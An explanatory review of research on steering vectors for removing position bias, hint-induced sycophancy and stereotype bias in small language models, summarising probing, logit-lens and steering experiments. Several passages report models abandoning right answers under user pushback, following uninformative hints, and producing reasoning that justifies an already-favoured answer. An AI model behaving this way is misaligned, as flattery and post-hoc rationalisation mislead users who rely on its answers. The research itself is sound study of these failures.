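# Steering vectors against mechanical bias in small language models: how they work and what the evidence shows

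## What a steering vector is and what is meant by mechanical bias

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to push models towards truthful answers, and towards or away from refusals and flattery. A narrower and less settled use is to remove biases unrelated to a question's content, in models small enough to run on a laptop.

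Suppose someone uses a small open model (one with up to about 10 billion parameters, which anyone can download) to sort customer complaints into four categories, listed in the prompt as options A to D. The model picks A far too often, whichever category A stands for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this bias with MMLU, a general knowledge test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They ran the test four times, putting every right answer under A, then B, then C, then D. A model that responded only to content would get the same score each time. Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had a gap of 15.3 points between its best letter and its worst. The gap grew to 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples, which normally improve a model's answers. The larger Qwen3-8B had gaps of 6.6 points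 without the examples and 6.2 with them.

Retraining the model takes hardware and data that this user may not have, and it may not remove the bias. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* that more training data is unlikely to cure a preference for certain positions unless the data is free of the bias, which nobody can guarantee. One could also ask each question with the options in every possible order and average the answers, but a question with four options must then be asked 24 times. A steering vector requires only one extra addition per token, and it can be used on modest hardware. For *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) ran four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and steered three of them, on a single laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

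### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first swaps each token of the prompt for a list of numbers, and these lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

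x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The layer adds its results to the list of numbers it received rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. Activations are long lists even in very small models. Of the two models studied in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per activation, and Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

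After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, become probabilities through a rule called softmax, which Buchanan and Foster (2026) set out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ, the temperature, is a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them. At a given temperature, the relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores. At a temperature of 1, a lead of one point makes "A" about 2.7 times as probable as "B", and a lead of two points makes it about 7.4 times as probable. A constant bias of one point towards "A" therefore doesn't change which answer is most probable when the right answer leads by five points, but it can when the scores are close.

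The model then writes a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so it can answer at once or first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought. An instruct model, trained to follow instructions, usually answers directly unless the prompt contains something like "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is trained further to write a long chain of thought every time. The two kinds can share an architecture and still respond differently to steering. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction which controlled an instruct model did not carry over cleanly to a related reasoning model.

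### Adding a vector

Steering changes the running total partway through the stack:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to the activation h at the chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. If v points towards the bias, αv is subtracted instead. Every later layer's computation uses the altered activation, so the change affects the answer scores. The activation can be pictured as a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, which steering moves the same distance in the same direction whatever the question.

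The simplest way to find a steering vector is to run the model on neutral and on biased examples, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other, as in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025). *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes a variant that trains one vector for every layer and freezes everything else. These vectors amount to only about 0.0016% of the parameters in a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

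In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that steering can work on average, but that its effect varies a good deal from one prompt to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. So although adding a constant vector seems well suited to cancelling a constant bias, it may not do so on any given question.

### Mechanical bias

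"Mechanical bias" is a working term for a preference that is triggered by an irrelevant feature of the prompt and is present before the model writes the first word of its answer. The literature has no settled name for this. The closest is probably "cue-induced bias", which Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* for the effects of users' hints, misleading worked examples and planted earlier answers. In a simple example from Adila and colleagues, two prompts ask whether Yosemite is in California, one requesting "yes or no" and the other "no or yes". The order of the options should not affect the answer.

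A model that prefers option A may favour the letter or the first place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes most of the effect to the letter, with place as a weaker and less regular cause. One reason may be that "A" is a more common token in English than "D", as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions. Moving the right answer from A to D cannot separate the two causes, because its letter and place change together. "Position bias" below covers both.

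### Readable early, or corrected by reasoning

The definition specifies when the bias is present but not how long it lasts, which has a separate test.

To test whether a bias is present before the model writes any of its answer, researchers train a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts whether the model is about to give the biased answer. Researchers usually report its performance as an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen biased case above a randomly chosen unbiased one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a model answers with a single letter, the scores for each letter are computed from this same activation, so any bias in the answer must be present there by the last layer. A successful probe also shows that a simple rule can detect the bias on new questions, often well before the last layer. Probes can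 fail even when the bias is strong. The two models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases when a user pushed back, yet the best AUROC on unseen questions was 0.58 for one and 0.55 for the other.

The other test compares the bias with and without reasoning. It rests on an analogy with human psychology, in which a slow System 2 can catch the mistakes of a fast, associative System 1. Buchanan and Foster liken a model's one-token choice to System 1. If the reasoning text works like System 2, bias should shrink as the model deliberates more. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) states this prediction explicitly.

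A bias that is present early may survive reasoning, because the same network writes the reasoning and may well produce reasons for the answer it was already likely to give. This also matters to the user with the complaints. If reasoning removes the bias, they can ask for reasoning and pay for the extra tokens, so a steering vector has to be compared with that option.

The effect of option order shrinks when models reason. When Li and colleagues added a request to think step by step, the gap on the English test fell from 15.3 points to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 6.6 to 5.0 for Qwen3-8B. The evidence that this bias can be detected early is less direct. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions. Using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written any options, they could predict better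 than chance where it would put the right answer. This is suggestive, but writing a question is a different task from answering one. Adila and colleagues found directions for option order in models that answer questions, but they extracted these directions from prompts that already included an answer.

A user's hint can also bias a model's answer. Gupta and colleagues put remarks such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" into prompts for five instruct models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single direction at the last prompt token separated the cases where the model would give in to the hint from those where it would not, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88 on datasets not used to find the direction. A hint can still affect the answer after the model has reasoned. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models of 2 to 3 billion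 parameters that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was X, then let them write a full chain of thought. The hint raised the log-odds of X (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers) by a roughly constant average amount across most starting probabilities. A rise of 1 takes an answer from 25% to about 48%. The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog were nearly level. Guo and colleagues did not run the same models without reasoning, so the experiment shows that the bias survives reasoning but not how much reasoning reduces it.

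The third example is a gender stereotype about occupations, such as the assumption that, given a man and a woman, the woman is the secretary. The usual test is BBQ, which describes people in a situation and asks a question with three possible answers: a stereotyped one, the opposite one and "cannot be determined", which is correct whenever the description doesn't settle the question. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on the gender questions from BBQ and three similar tests. In Llama-3-8B, step-by-step prompting reduced the lean towards stereotyped answers from 0.235 to 0.057 on BBQ, on a scale where 0 is balanced, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.20 on another of the tests. Across all the models, they concluded that such prompting does not reliably reduce bias. *Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social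 Bias in LLMs* (2024) had reported more encouraging results, with up to 19 percent fewer stereotyped judgements from the best combinations of prompts, including chain of thought.

Pearman and colleagues could also predict from activations which type of answer the model would give, but they took those activations from the reasoning text, after the model had begun to write. Their result shows that the stereotype can still be detected during reasoning. Other evidence is needed to establish whether it was present before the first word, which is what makes a bias mechanical in the strict sense.

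### What "removed" would require

Many steering experiments reduce a bias. We should say that a vector has removed one only if the bias falls to about zero, accuracy stays the same, a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect, and the steering vector also works on prompts that were not used to build it.

Steering can reduce a bias and still leave most of its effect in place. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted their directions at a strength that kept at least 90% of correct answers correct, they corrected 7–20% of the answers that the biases had made wrong.

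A test of steering also has to measure accuracy, because a strong enough push could remove a preference for option A by making the model answer at random. But accuracy can stay the same even when the model loses a useful behavior. Lee steered Qwen3-4B to stop abandoning right answers when a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the share it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero. The share of wrong answers it corrected under the same challenge also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the total score.

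Steering with a random vector tests whether the chosen direction matters, since any large disturbance can disrupt a habit. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used learned directions to cut a bias score by 26–32% in two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Random directions also cut the score, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. The contrast was much clearer in the smaller models that Gupta and colleagues tested, where random directions recovered under 5% of the spoiled answers.

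A direction should be tested on new prompts because activations have so many dimensions. With 1,536 numbers per example and only 52 examples, some direction will nearly always separate two groups, even if the grouping is meaningless. In a pilot of that size, Aamir and Bin Adil got an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build the direction and 0.53 on held-out questions. The new prompts should also differ in wording. An early probe by Huang and colleagues classified more than 99% of held-out prompts correctly, but only because it had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully that began every unbiased prompt.

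## How a bias takes hold before the first word of the answer

Studies of biased answers often count how many times a model switches to the wrong option. That count depends on both how strong the irrelevant cue was and how unsure the model already was. In their experiment with professors, friends and dogs, Guo and colleagues separated these two effects by estimating the probability of each answer with and without the cue.

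The experiment tested Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, it used 800 MMLU questions and one target option per question, right or wrong, chosen so that the targets' probabilities without a hint covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Each hint was one added line, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Qwen and Gemma answered every question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint, while SmolLM3 did so 200 times. The target's probability was the share of answers that chose it. The options stayed in the same order throughout, so a preference for a letter can't explain the difference between answers with and without a hint.

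The dog's opinion raised the target's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The professor's opinion raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. The average shifts were nearly the same for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%. Above 90%, the measured shift was smaller, partly because 500 runs are too few to distinguish a very high probability from certainty.

### The exponential tilt

Guo and colleagues describe the effect of a hint with a formula called an exponential tilt. If P(j) is the probability of option j without the hint, and the hint names option i, then

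P(i | hint) = P(i) · e^Δ / Z

P(j | hint) = P(j) / Z for every other option j

where Z = 1 − P(i) + P(i) · e^Δ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hint multiplies the weight of one option and leaves the rest alone, which is the same as adding Δ to the log-odds of the hinted option.

If a hint raises the logit of the answer it names by 1.5, the odds of that answer become about 4.5 times as high, since e^1.5 is about 4.5. For example, a model might give 50% to A, the right answer, 20% to B, 20% to C and 10% to D without a hint. If the hint names B, B rises to about 53%, while A falls to 29%, C to 12% and D to 6%. The most probable answer is now wrong, although A is still two and a half times as probable as C. If B had started at 90%, the same shift would have raised it only to about 98%.

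The formula also predicts that the options the hint doesn't mention keep their relative probabilities, and they roughly did. A tilt with one fitted number per question and source removed 95–99% of the average gap between the hinted and unhinted distributions, measured by KL divergence.

Following a professor's hint can be reasonable, since the professor may well know the answer. To test whether the models took the source's reliability into account, Guo and colleagues replaced the professor with a "predictor" of stated accuracy r, which picked evenly among the three wrong options whenever it erred. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the option it chose should then move by log(3r / (1 − r)). At an accuracy of 25% this is zero, because the predictor is only guessing, yet the log-odds rose by 2.70 in Qwen and 1.59 in Gemma. At a stated accuracy of 0%, which should rule out the predictor's choice,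 they still rose by 2.00 and 1.72. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

The wording of the hint had some effect on the models. A professor who thought the answer was *not* X lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them, but only by about 0.44. The shift therefore depends on the description of the source, but far too weakly, and a percentage has much less effect than a plain "not". The response to the professor fits the definition of a mechanical bias only in part, and less well than the response to the guessing predictor, because a professor's opinion, unlike the order of the options, is relevant to the answer.

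The origin of the shift is less certain. Guo and colleagues propose reward training as a possible cause. If training gives a reward R for choosing the hinted answer and applies a penalty of weight β for drifting away from the original model, the optimal model adds exactly R/β to the original model's log-odds of the hinted answer on the same prompt. In a tiny model trained on made-up questions, they rewarded agreement with an informative and an uninformative source equally, and the uninformative source gained a substantial influence on the answers. They could not test the idea in the three real models because they had no training checkpoints for them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared checkpoints for SmolLM3 and two other model families. It traces most sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) to pre-training and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns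 from example answers, and finds a smaller contribution from training on preferences. That counts against reward as the main cause, at least in SmolLM3.

### What a constant vector could cancel

If a bias adds about the same amount to the log-odds on every prompt, the obvious remedy is to subtract that amount. A steering vector added at the last layer comes close to doing this. Each token's score is the dot product of the activation h and that token's fixed weights w, so adding the steering vector v with strength α changes the score from w·h to w·h + α(w·v). The second term doesn't depend on the prompt, if we ignore a rescaling step just before the scores are computed. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers may transform the change differently for different prompts, so its effect on the score isn't guaranteed to be constant.

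Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that the effect is close to constant even so. In their account, the log-odds of a behaviour are a sum of the model's prior leaning and the evidence in the prompt, and steering changes only the prior:

log-odds = prior + evidence + α · k

Here k is a fixed number for a given vector. The tests mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts containing up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and steered the model towards or away from that persona. Predictions for steering strengths not used in the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Personas are very different from hints and option order, but if the same sum holds for those too, a bias of size Δ disappears when αk equals −Δ.

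A bias towards hints is more complicated than a bias towards option A, because the favoured letter changes with the hint. A vector that makes "B" less probable helps when the hint names B but does harm when it names C. The vector therefore has to represent something like "go along with the hint", whatever the letter. The single direction that Gupta and colleagues found in five instruct models suggests that small models may have such a direction.

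The bigger problem is that the shift is constant only on average. Guo and colleagues split it into two parts:

Δ = (strength of the source) + η(question, hinted answer)

The second part, η, averages about zero across questions but is large on individual ones. Under the dog hint, the standard deviation of the shift across questions was about 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, including some sampling noise. If a vector subtracts 2.40 from Qwen's log-odds on every question, the average bias becomes zero. But on a question where the dog hint had added 3.6, 1.2 remains, enough to raise an answer's probability from 20% to 45%. Where the hint had added only 1.2, the vector subtracts too much and lowers that probability from 20% to 7%, even though the hinted answer may be correct. A vector set for the dog hint would also leave about 1.5 of the professor hint's effect in place.

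Questions on which the dog had a strong effect were mostly those on which the friend did too, with a correlation of 0.86 in Qwen, so the variation isn't random. Knowing two sources' effects on a question cut the error in predicting the third's effect by a factor of roughly three to four. In principle, one could then choose a different strength for each question. But these estimates took hundreds of runs per question, and anyone who can do that many runs and knows where the hint is could delete the hint instead.

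### Where the preference sits

The models in the hint study reasoned before they answered, so the shifts in their answers can't show when the preference arose. Models that answer with a single letter are more useful for this, because any preference that affects the answer must arise before they write anything.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters MMLU questions preceded by a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers, to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the results with and without the opinion were similar for about the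 first ten layers. They diverged from about layer 16, and by layer 19 the user's wrong answer was ahead. With the opinion in the prompt, the right answer never built up the lead it otherwise gained in these layers. Swapping in different activations at the critical layers reduced the agreement, so the late change is at least partly a cause of the answer.

Claims of expertise made almost no difference in these models, at most 4.4 percentage points, whereas in the hint study a hint from a professor clearly had more influence than one from a dog. In the first set-up, the user claims the expertise and the model answers at once, while in the hint study the expert is a third party and the model reasons first. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences.

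For option order, the best evidence of an early preference still comes from Tang and colleagues' work on question writing. Llama-3.2-3B, the model they steered, put the right answer first in about 47% of the questions it wrote. Their probe at the end of the question worked best around layers 14 to 16 of this model.

They then ran a causal test on 200 questions whose right answer the model had placed under A. They built a steering vector from the difference between the average activations for A and B questions. Adding it at layer 13, on the next-to-last token of the question, moved 22.2% of the answers to B, while random vectors of the same length moved about 8–10%. The direction therefore matters, but random vectors achieved about 40% of the effect, and more than three quarters of the answers did not move to B even with the steering vector.

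Some of the answers that did move are also less impressive than the figure suggests. The vector took effect while the model was still writing the question, and sometimes the question changed too. "What is the world's largest desert?", with the Sahara under A, became "What is the largest continent?", with Asia under B. In another case, the question and all four options stayed the same and only the answer letter changed, which made a correct answer wrong. The vector influences where the answer goes, but Tang and colleagues conclude that position is tied to the rest of what the model writes and isn't controlled separately.

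Stereotypes are the third case. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) looks at the last token of the prompt, whereas Pearman and colleagues probed the reasoning text. Its method, ATLAS, deals with prompts that name two people or groups and give no basis for choosing between them. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio b is the probability of the favoured answer divided by that of the other, so a neutral model has a ratio of 1.

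At each layer, ATLAS measures the last token's attention to each of the two names, meaning how strongly it draws on information from them. This attention was typically highest in the last third of the layers. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, it peaked around layer 20. ATLAS then picks the three layers with the most attention to the favoured name and scales that attention down. For each prompt, it searches for the scaling factor that brings b closest to 1.

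On the BBQ questions, scaling these layers in GPT-J reduced the bias ratio more than scaling random, middle or bottom-ranked layers. For questions about age, the average of exp(1 − b), which is 1 for a neutral model, rose from 0.309 to 0.746. If every prompt had the same ratio, that ratio would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.3. The gain in Llama 3 8B was much smaller, from 0.399 to 0.514. Swapping the order of the two names barely changed GPT-J's scores, so the bias depends on the people rather than the order in which they are named.

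Because ATLAS searches for whatever factor brings the ratio nearest to 1, some improvement is built in, and the comparison between layers is stronger evidence. But the late layers may simply be where the model retrieves the name it is about to write. Reducing attention there would then make the name less probable whatever caused the preference, which could have arisen earlier. Adiga and colleagues found a place where the preference can be changed before the first word, but it may not start there. They also adjust attention separately for each prompt, so their success doesn't show that one fixed vector would work.

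### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the biased answer, but the later layers may not use this information, or may not use it along the direction the probe found. A steering vector that removes an unused direction will leave the bias unchanged.

Probes can easily land on directions the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that in a finite sample, chance alone gives even an unused direction some correlation with the quantity of interest. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, split the direction found by a probe for true and false statements into smaller features, then deleted some of them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Deleting features chosen partly for how active they were flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as deleting the features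 most closely aligned with the probe.

A probe can also miss activations that affect a model's output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that affected the count even though a probe could barely read them, and final-layer activations that were easy to read but had no effect. So although Aamir and Bin Adil's probes were weak, their two models may still have had an internal cause for giving in to users that this kind of probe didn't find.

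A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason about puzzles with several candidate answers, and trained two probes on the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name and was right 97% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22% of the time, hardly better than chance. This pattern did not hold in Qwen3-8B, where, with a different task and a different probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to predict.

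In a model that answers with one letter, a late-layer probe on the prompt's last token may likewise add little to the answer scores. Evidence of an early preference is more convincing when other text comes between the probed token and the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found such evidence in five instruct models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used the activation at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" to predict which of two answers the model would give after reasoning. They shuffled which answer came under A, so the probe had to pick up the answer's content rather than its letter. On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. On logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped the models more, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

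The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped more answers than adding vectors of the same length at right angles to it, and the reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One model, steered towards the wrong answer to a question about sports, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A model's early preference for an answer can evidently shape the reasoning that is meant to test that answer.

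The evidence for debiasing vectors is still indirect. Cox and colleagues studied answers in general, not biased ones specifically. Changing an answer with a strong vector also does not show that the model normally depends on that direction. Showing that would require removing the direction and seeing the bias shrink. Their vector stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing the answer token directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success in predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

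## Which biases reasoning corrects and which it leaves

If reasoning text corrects a model's biases the way deliberation can correct a person's, a bias should shrink when the model reasons, and shrink further with longer reasoning.

Reasoning could produce this result by weakening the bias or by strengthening the case for the right answer enough to outweigh it. For example, if the content of a two-option question favors the right answer, B, by 1 point of log-odds and the model's bias favors A by 1.5 points, the model picks A. If reasoning raises B's lead on content to 5 points, the model picks B, even though its bias toward A hasn't changed. Studies that count right answers record an improvement either way. But a bias that reasoning has only outweighed can still determine the answer to a harder question, or to one with no right answer.

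### Option order when one answer is right

Li and colleagues tested the effect of option order on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap between the best and worst letters in six of them. The gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.7 in Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4, but stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B with worked examples in the prompt, where the gap fell from 56.9 points to 5.5 when the examples included reasoning as well as answers.

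The study concludes that position bias is more severe in models below 32 billion parameters. The figures for direct answers support this only loosely, since the gap in Qwen3-235B was nearly twice the gap in Qwen3-8B. The pattern is clearer with step-by-step reasoning, where the two small models kept gaps of about 5 points and the six larger ones had gaps of 1.5 to 3.6 points. A 5-point gap is more than chance would produce, because with about 14,000 questions a model with no preference would usually have a gap of less than one point.

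The remaining bias was larger outside English. On parallel questions in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, again with a request to think step by step, the gap ranged from 12.8 to 20.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 6.6 to 12.8 for Qwen3-8B. So a user whose complaints are in Spanish can't count on reasoning to remove the preference for option A.

The study's strongest claim is that reasoning models are almost immune to position bias. Li and colleagues tested this only on two very large models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in thinking mode, and V4 had little bias to remove.

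A second experiment suggests how the correction works. The researchers placed the one document containing the answer among 19 others and varied its position. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about two thirds of these, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had overlooked the most relevant one. Thinking helped because the model compared the candidates more thoroughly. It therefore seems to strengthen the case for the right answer more than it weakens the model's preference for certain positions in the list.

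Second-hand evidence on a smaller reasoning model is less encouraging. The website Neuronfeed summarises an experiment in which researchers cut off the reasoning of R1-Qwen-7B at different points and let the model continue. The later the cut, the more often the model switched to an option in the favoured position, with the share rising from 16% to 32%. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the bias was close to zero overall but reappeared in the longest quarter of its reasoning texts. A news summary is weak evidence, but if the result is right, longer reasoning can increase position bias in a small model.

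### Option order when no answer is right

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios. One might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Nothing in the prompt settles whether the extra return is worth the extra risk. Every pair appeared twice, with the labels A and B swapped, so that the effect of position could be separated from the effect of content. In simplified notation, their model of the choice is

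score(A) − score(B) = c + κ(V_A − V_B)

V is a portfolio's value, its expected return minus a penalty for risk. The number κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the scores, and c is a bonus for the portfolio listed first, under the letter A. A negative c favours B.

In a robustness check, they told four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before giving a final choice. The bonus grew in three of the models and changed direction in the fourth:

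| Model | c, direct answer | c, with reasoning | c/κ, direct answer | c/κ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

For two equally good portfolios, the change in Llama 3.1 8B raises the probability of A from 54% to 93%.

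Part of the increase could arise because a model has largely settled on an answer once it has written out its reasons. All its score differences may then grow, including those that come from content. The estimates of κ did rise, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama. Dividing c by κ accounts for this by expressing the bonus in units of value, where one extra percentage point of expected return is worth one unit before the penalty for risk. In all four models, the bonus grew in these units too, so reasoning increased the weight of position relative to content.

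The change of direction in Qwen3-8B means less than it seems to, because the model's average bonus depends on which pairs are in the test. It leans towards A on some pairs and towards B on others. The table uses pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for statistical efficiency. When they drew pairs at random instead, Qwen3-8B's bonus was about −0.99 even without reasoning. In the other three models, random pairs gave much the same bonus as the selected ones. Because Qwen3-8B's lean changes sign from pair to pair, one fixed steering correction can't cancel it.

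Fine-tuning corrected a bias that reasoning did not. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk, with a penalty for any difference between the two orders of a pair. In one of the two resulting models, the bonus was −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What could explain the conflict

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Reasoning slightly narrowed its gap on general knowledge questions, but reversed its bias on portfolios and made it larger. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ.

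An accuracy gap registers position bias only where the bias changes the answer, whereas c registers it everywhere. Both results could hold if reasoning preserves or even strengthens the preference for a position but gives the right answer a much larger lead. This is a conjecture, because neither study measured both quantities on the same questions.

The difference between the tasks fits this explanation. Buchanan and Foster tested seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and counted how often position decided a direct answer, meaning that the model chose the same letter in both orders. When one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% of the comparisons in which more return came with more risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that the model valued about equally. Qwen3-8B reached 53% on these near-ties.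 Reasoning can turn a near-tie on a factual question into a clear lead, but a portfolio question may have no better option to find, and the reasoning text may only justify the option that the model already favoured.

The prompts differ as well. "Let's think step by step" is an instruction to work out a solution, while an instruction to explain one's reasoning may lead the model to justify an answer. Wording had a large effect even on direct answers. Ministral 3 8B strongly favoured one label when the two portfolios were identical, but it came much closer to an even split when the same numbers appeared in a compact table. Nobody has tried the two reasoning prompts on the same task, so how much the difference between them contributes to the conflicting results is unknown.

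### Reasoning models as judges

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with and without a right answer, though only in large models. The models acted as judges, picking either the right answer out of ten or the better of two replies, as measured by human preference. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, from the same family but without reasoning training.

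On chemistry questions, moving the right answer from first place to last lowered V3's accuracy by 20 points and R1's by one point. On pairs of replies, both models favoured whichever came second. Averaged over four datasets, V3's accuracy was about 35 points higher when the better reply came second, and R1's was 11 points higher. R1 thus showed almost no bias on facts but some on preferences, as the difference in tasks would suggest, though still much less than V3. The reasoning prompt, by contrast, increased the bias in three of the small models that chose portfolios, so reasoning training or model size probably matters as well as the task.

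Reasoning training may also introduce biases. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspected that reasoning models favour later options because conclusions follow deliberation in their training texts. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two replies, the DeepSeek models favoured the second more strongly. This included V3, which is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training is unlikely to be the only cause.

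The same study also tested misleading hints. A false claim that most people preferred the worse reply cut R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% on one dataset and V3's from 70% to 25%. On history questions, a similar claim about a wrong answer lowered R1's accuracy only from 82% to 80%. A made-up expert source was more persuasive, lowering accuracy on chemistry questions from 91% to 78% for R1 and from 51% to 20% for V3.

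A large reasoning model can resist many hints when it can check the facts, but small ones seem to manage this less well. A factual question makes hints easier to resist only if the model can work out the answer. The three small reasoning models in Guo and colleagues' experiment also had factual questions, yet even a dog's opinion swayed them.

### Anchoring, framing and other errors of judgement

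Most of these experiments compare reasoning with no reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, from October 2026, also tests whether more reasoning means less bias. It uses 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases:

- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it
- framing, in which the choice depends on whether the text describes gains or losses
- loss aversion, in which losses weigh more than equal gains
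- escalation of commitment, in which past investment justifies further investment
- availability, in which examples that come easily to mind seem more common
- confirmation bias, in which evidence for an existing belief counts for more

Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the irrelevant feature added, and the models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model's answers shifted the way people's typically do. The experiment sampled every combination of model, scenario, version and reasoning allowance ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls to seven models from four families.

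The requested allowances were 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but the models did not use them as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three nonzero allowances, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model wrote more than 1,000 tokens even when the allowance was zero. The analysis therefore relies on the number of tokens the models actually used.

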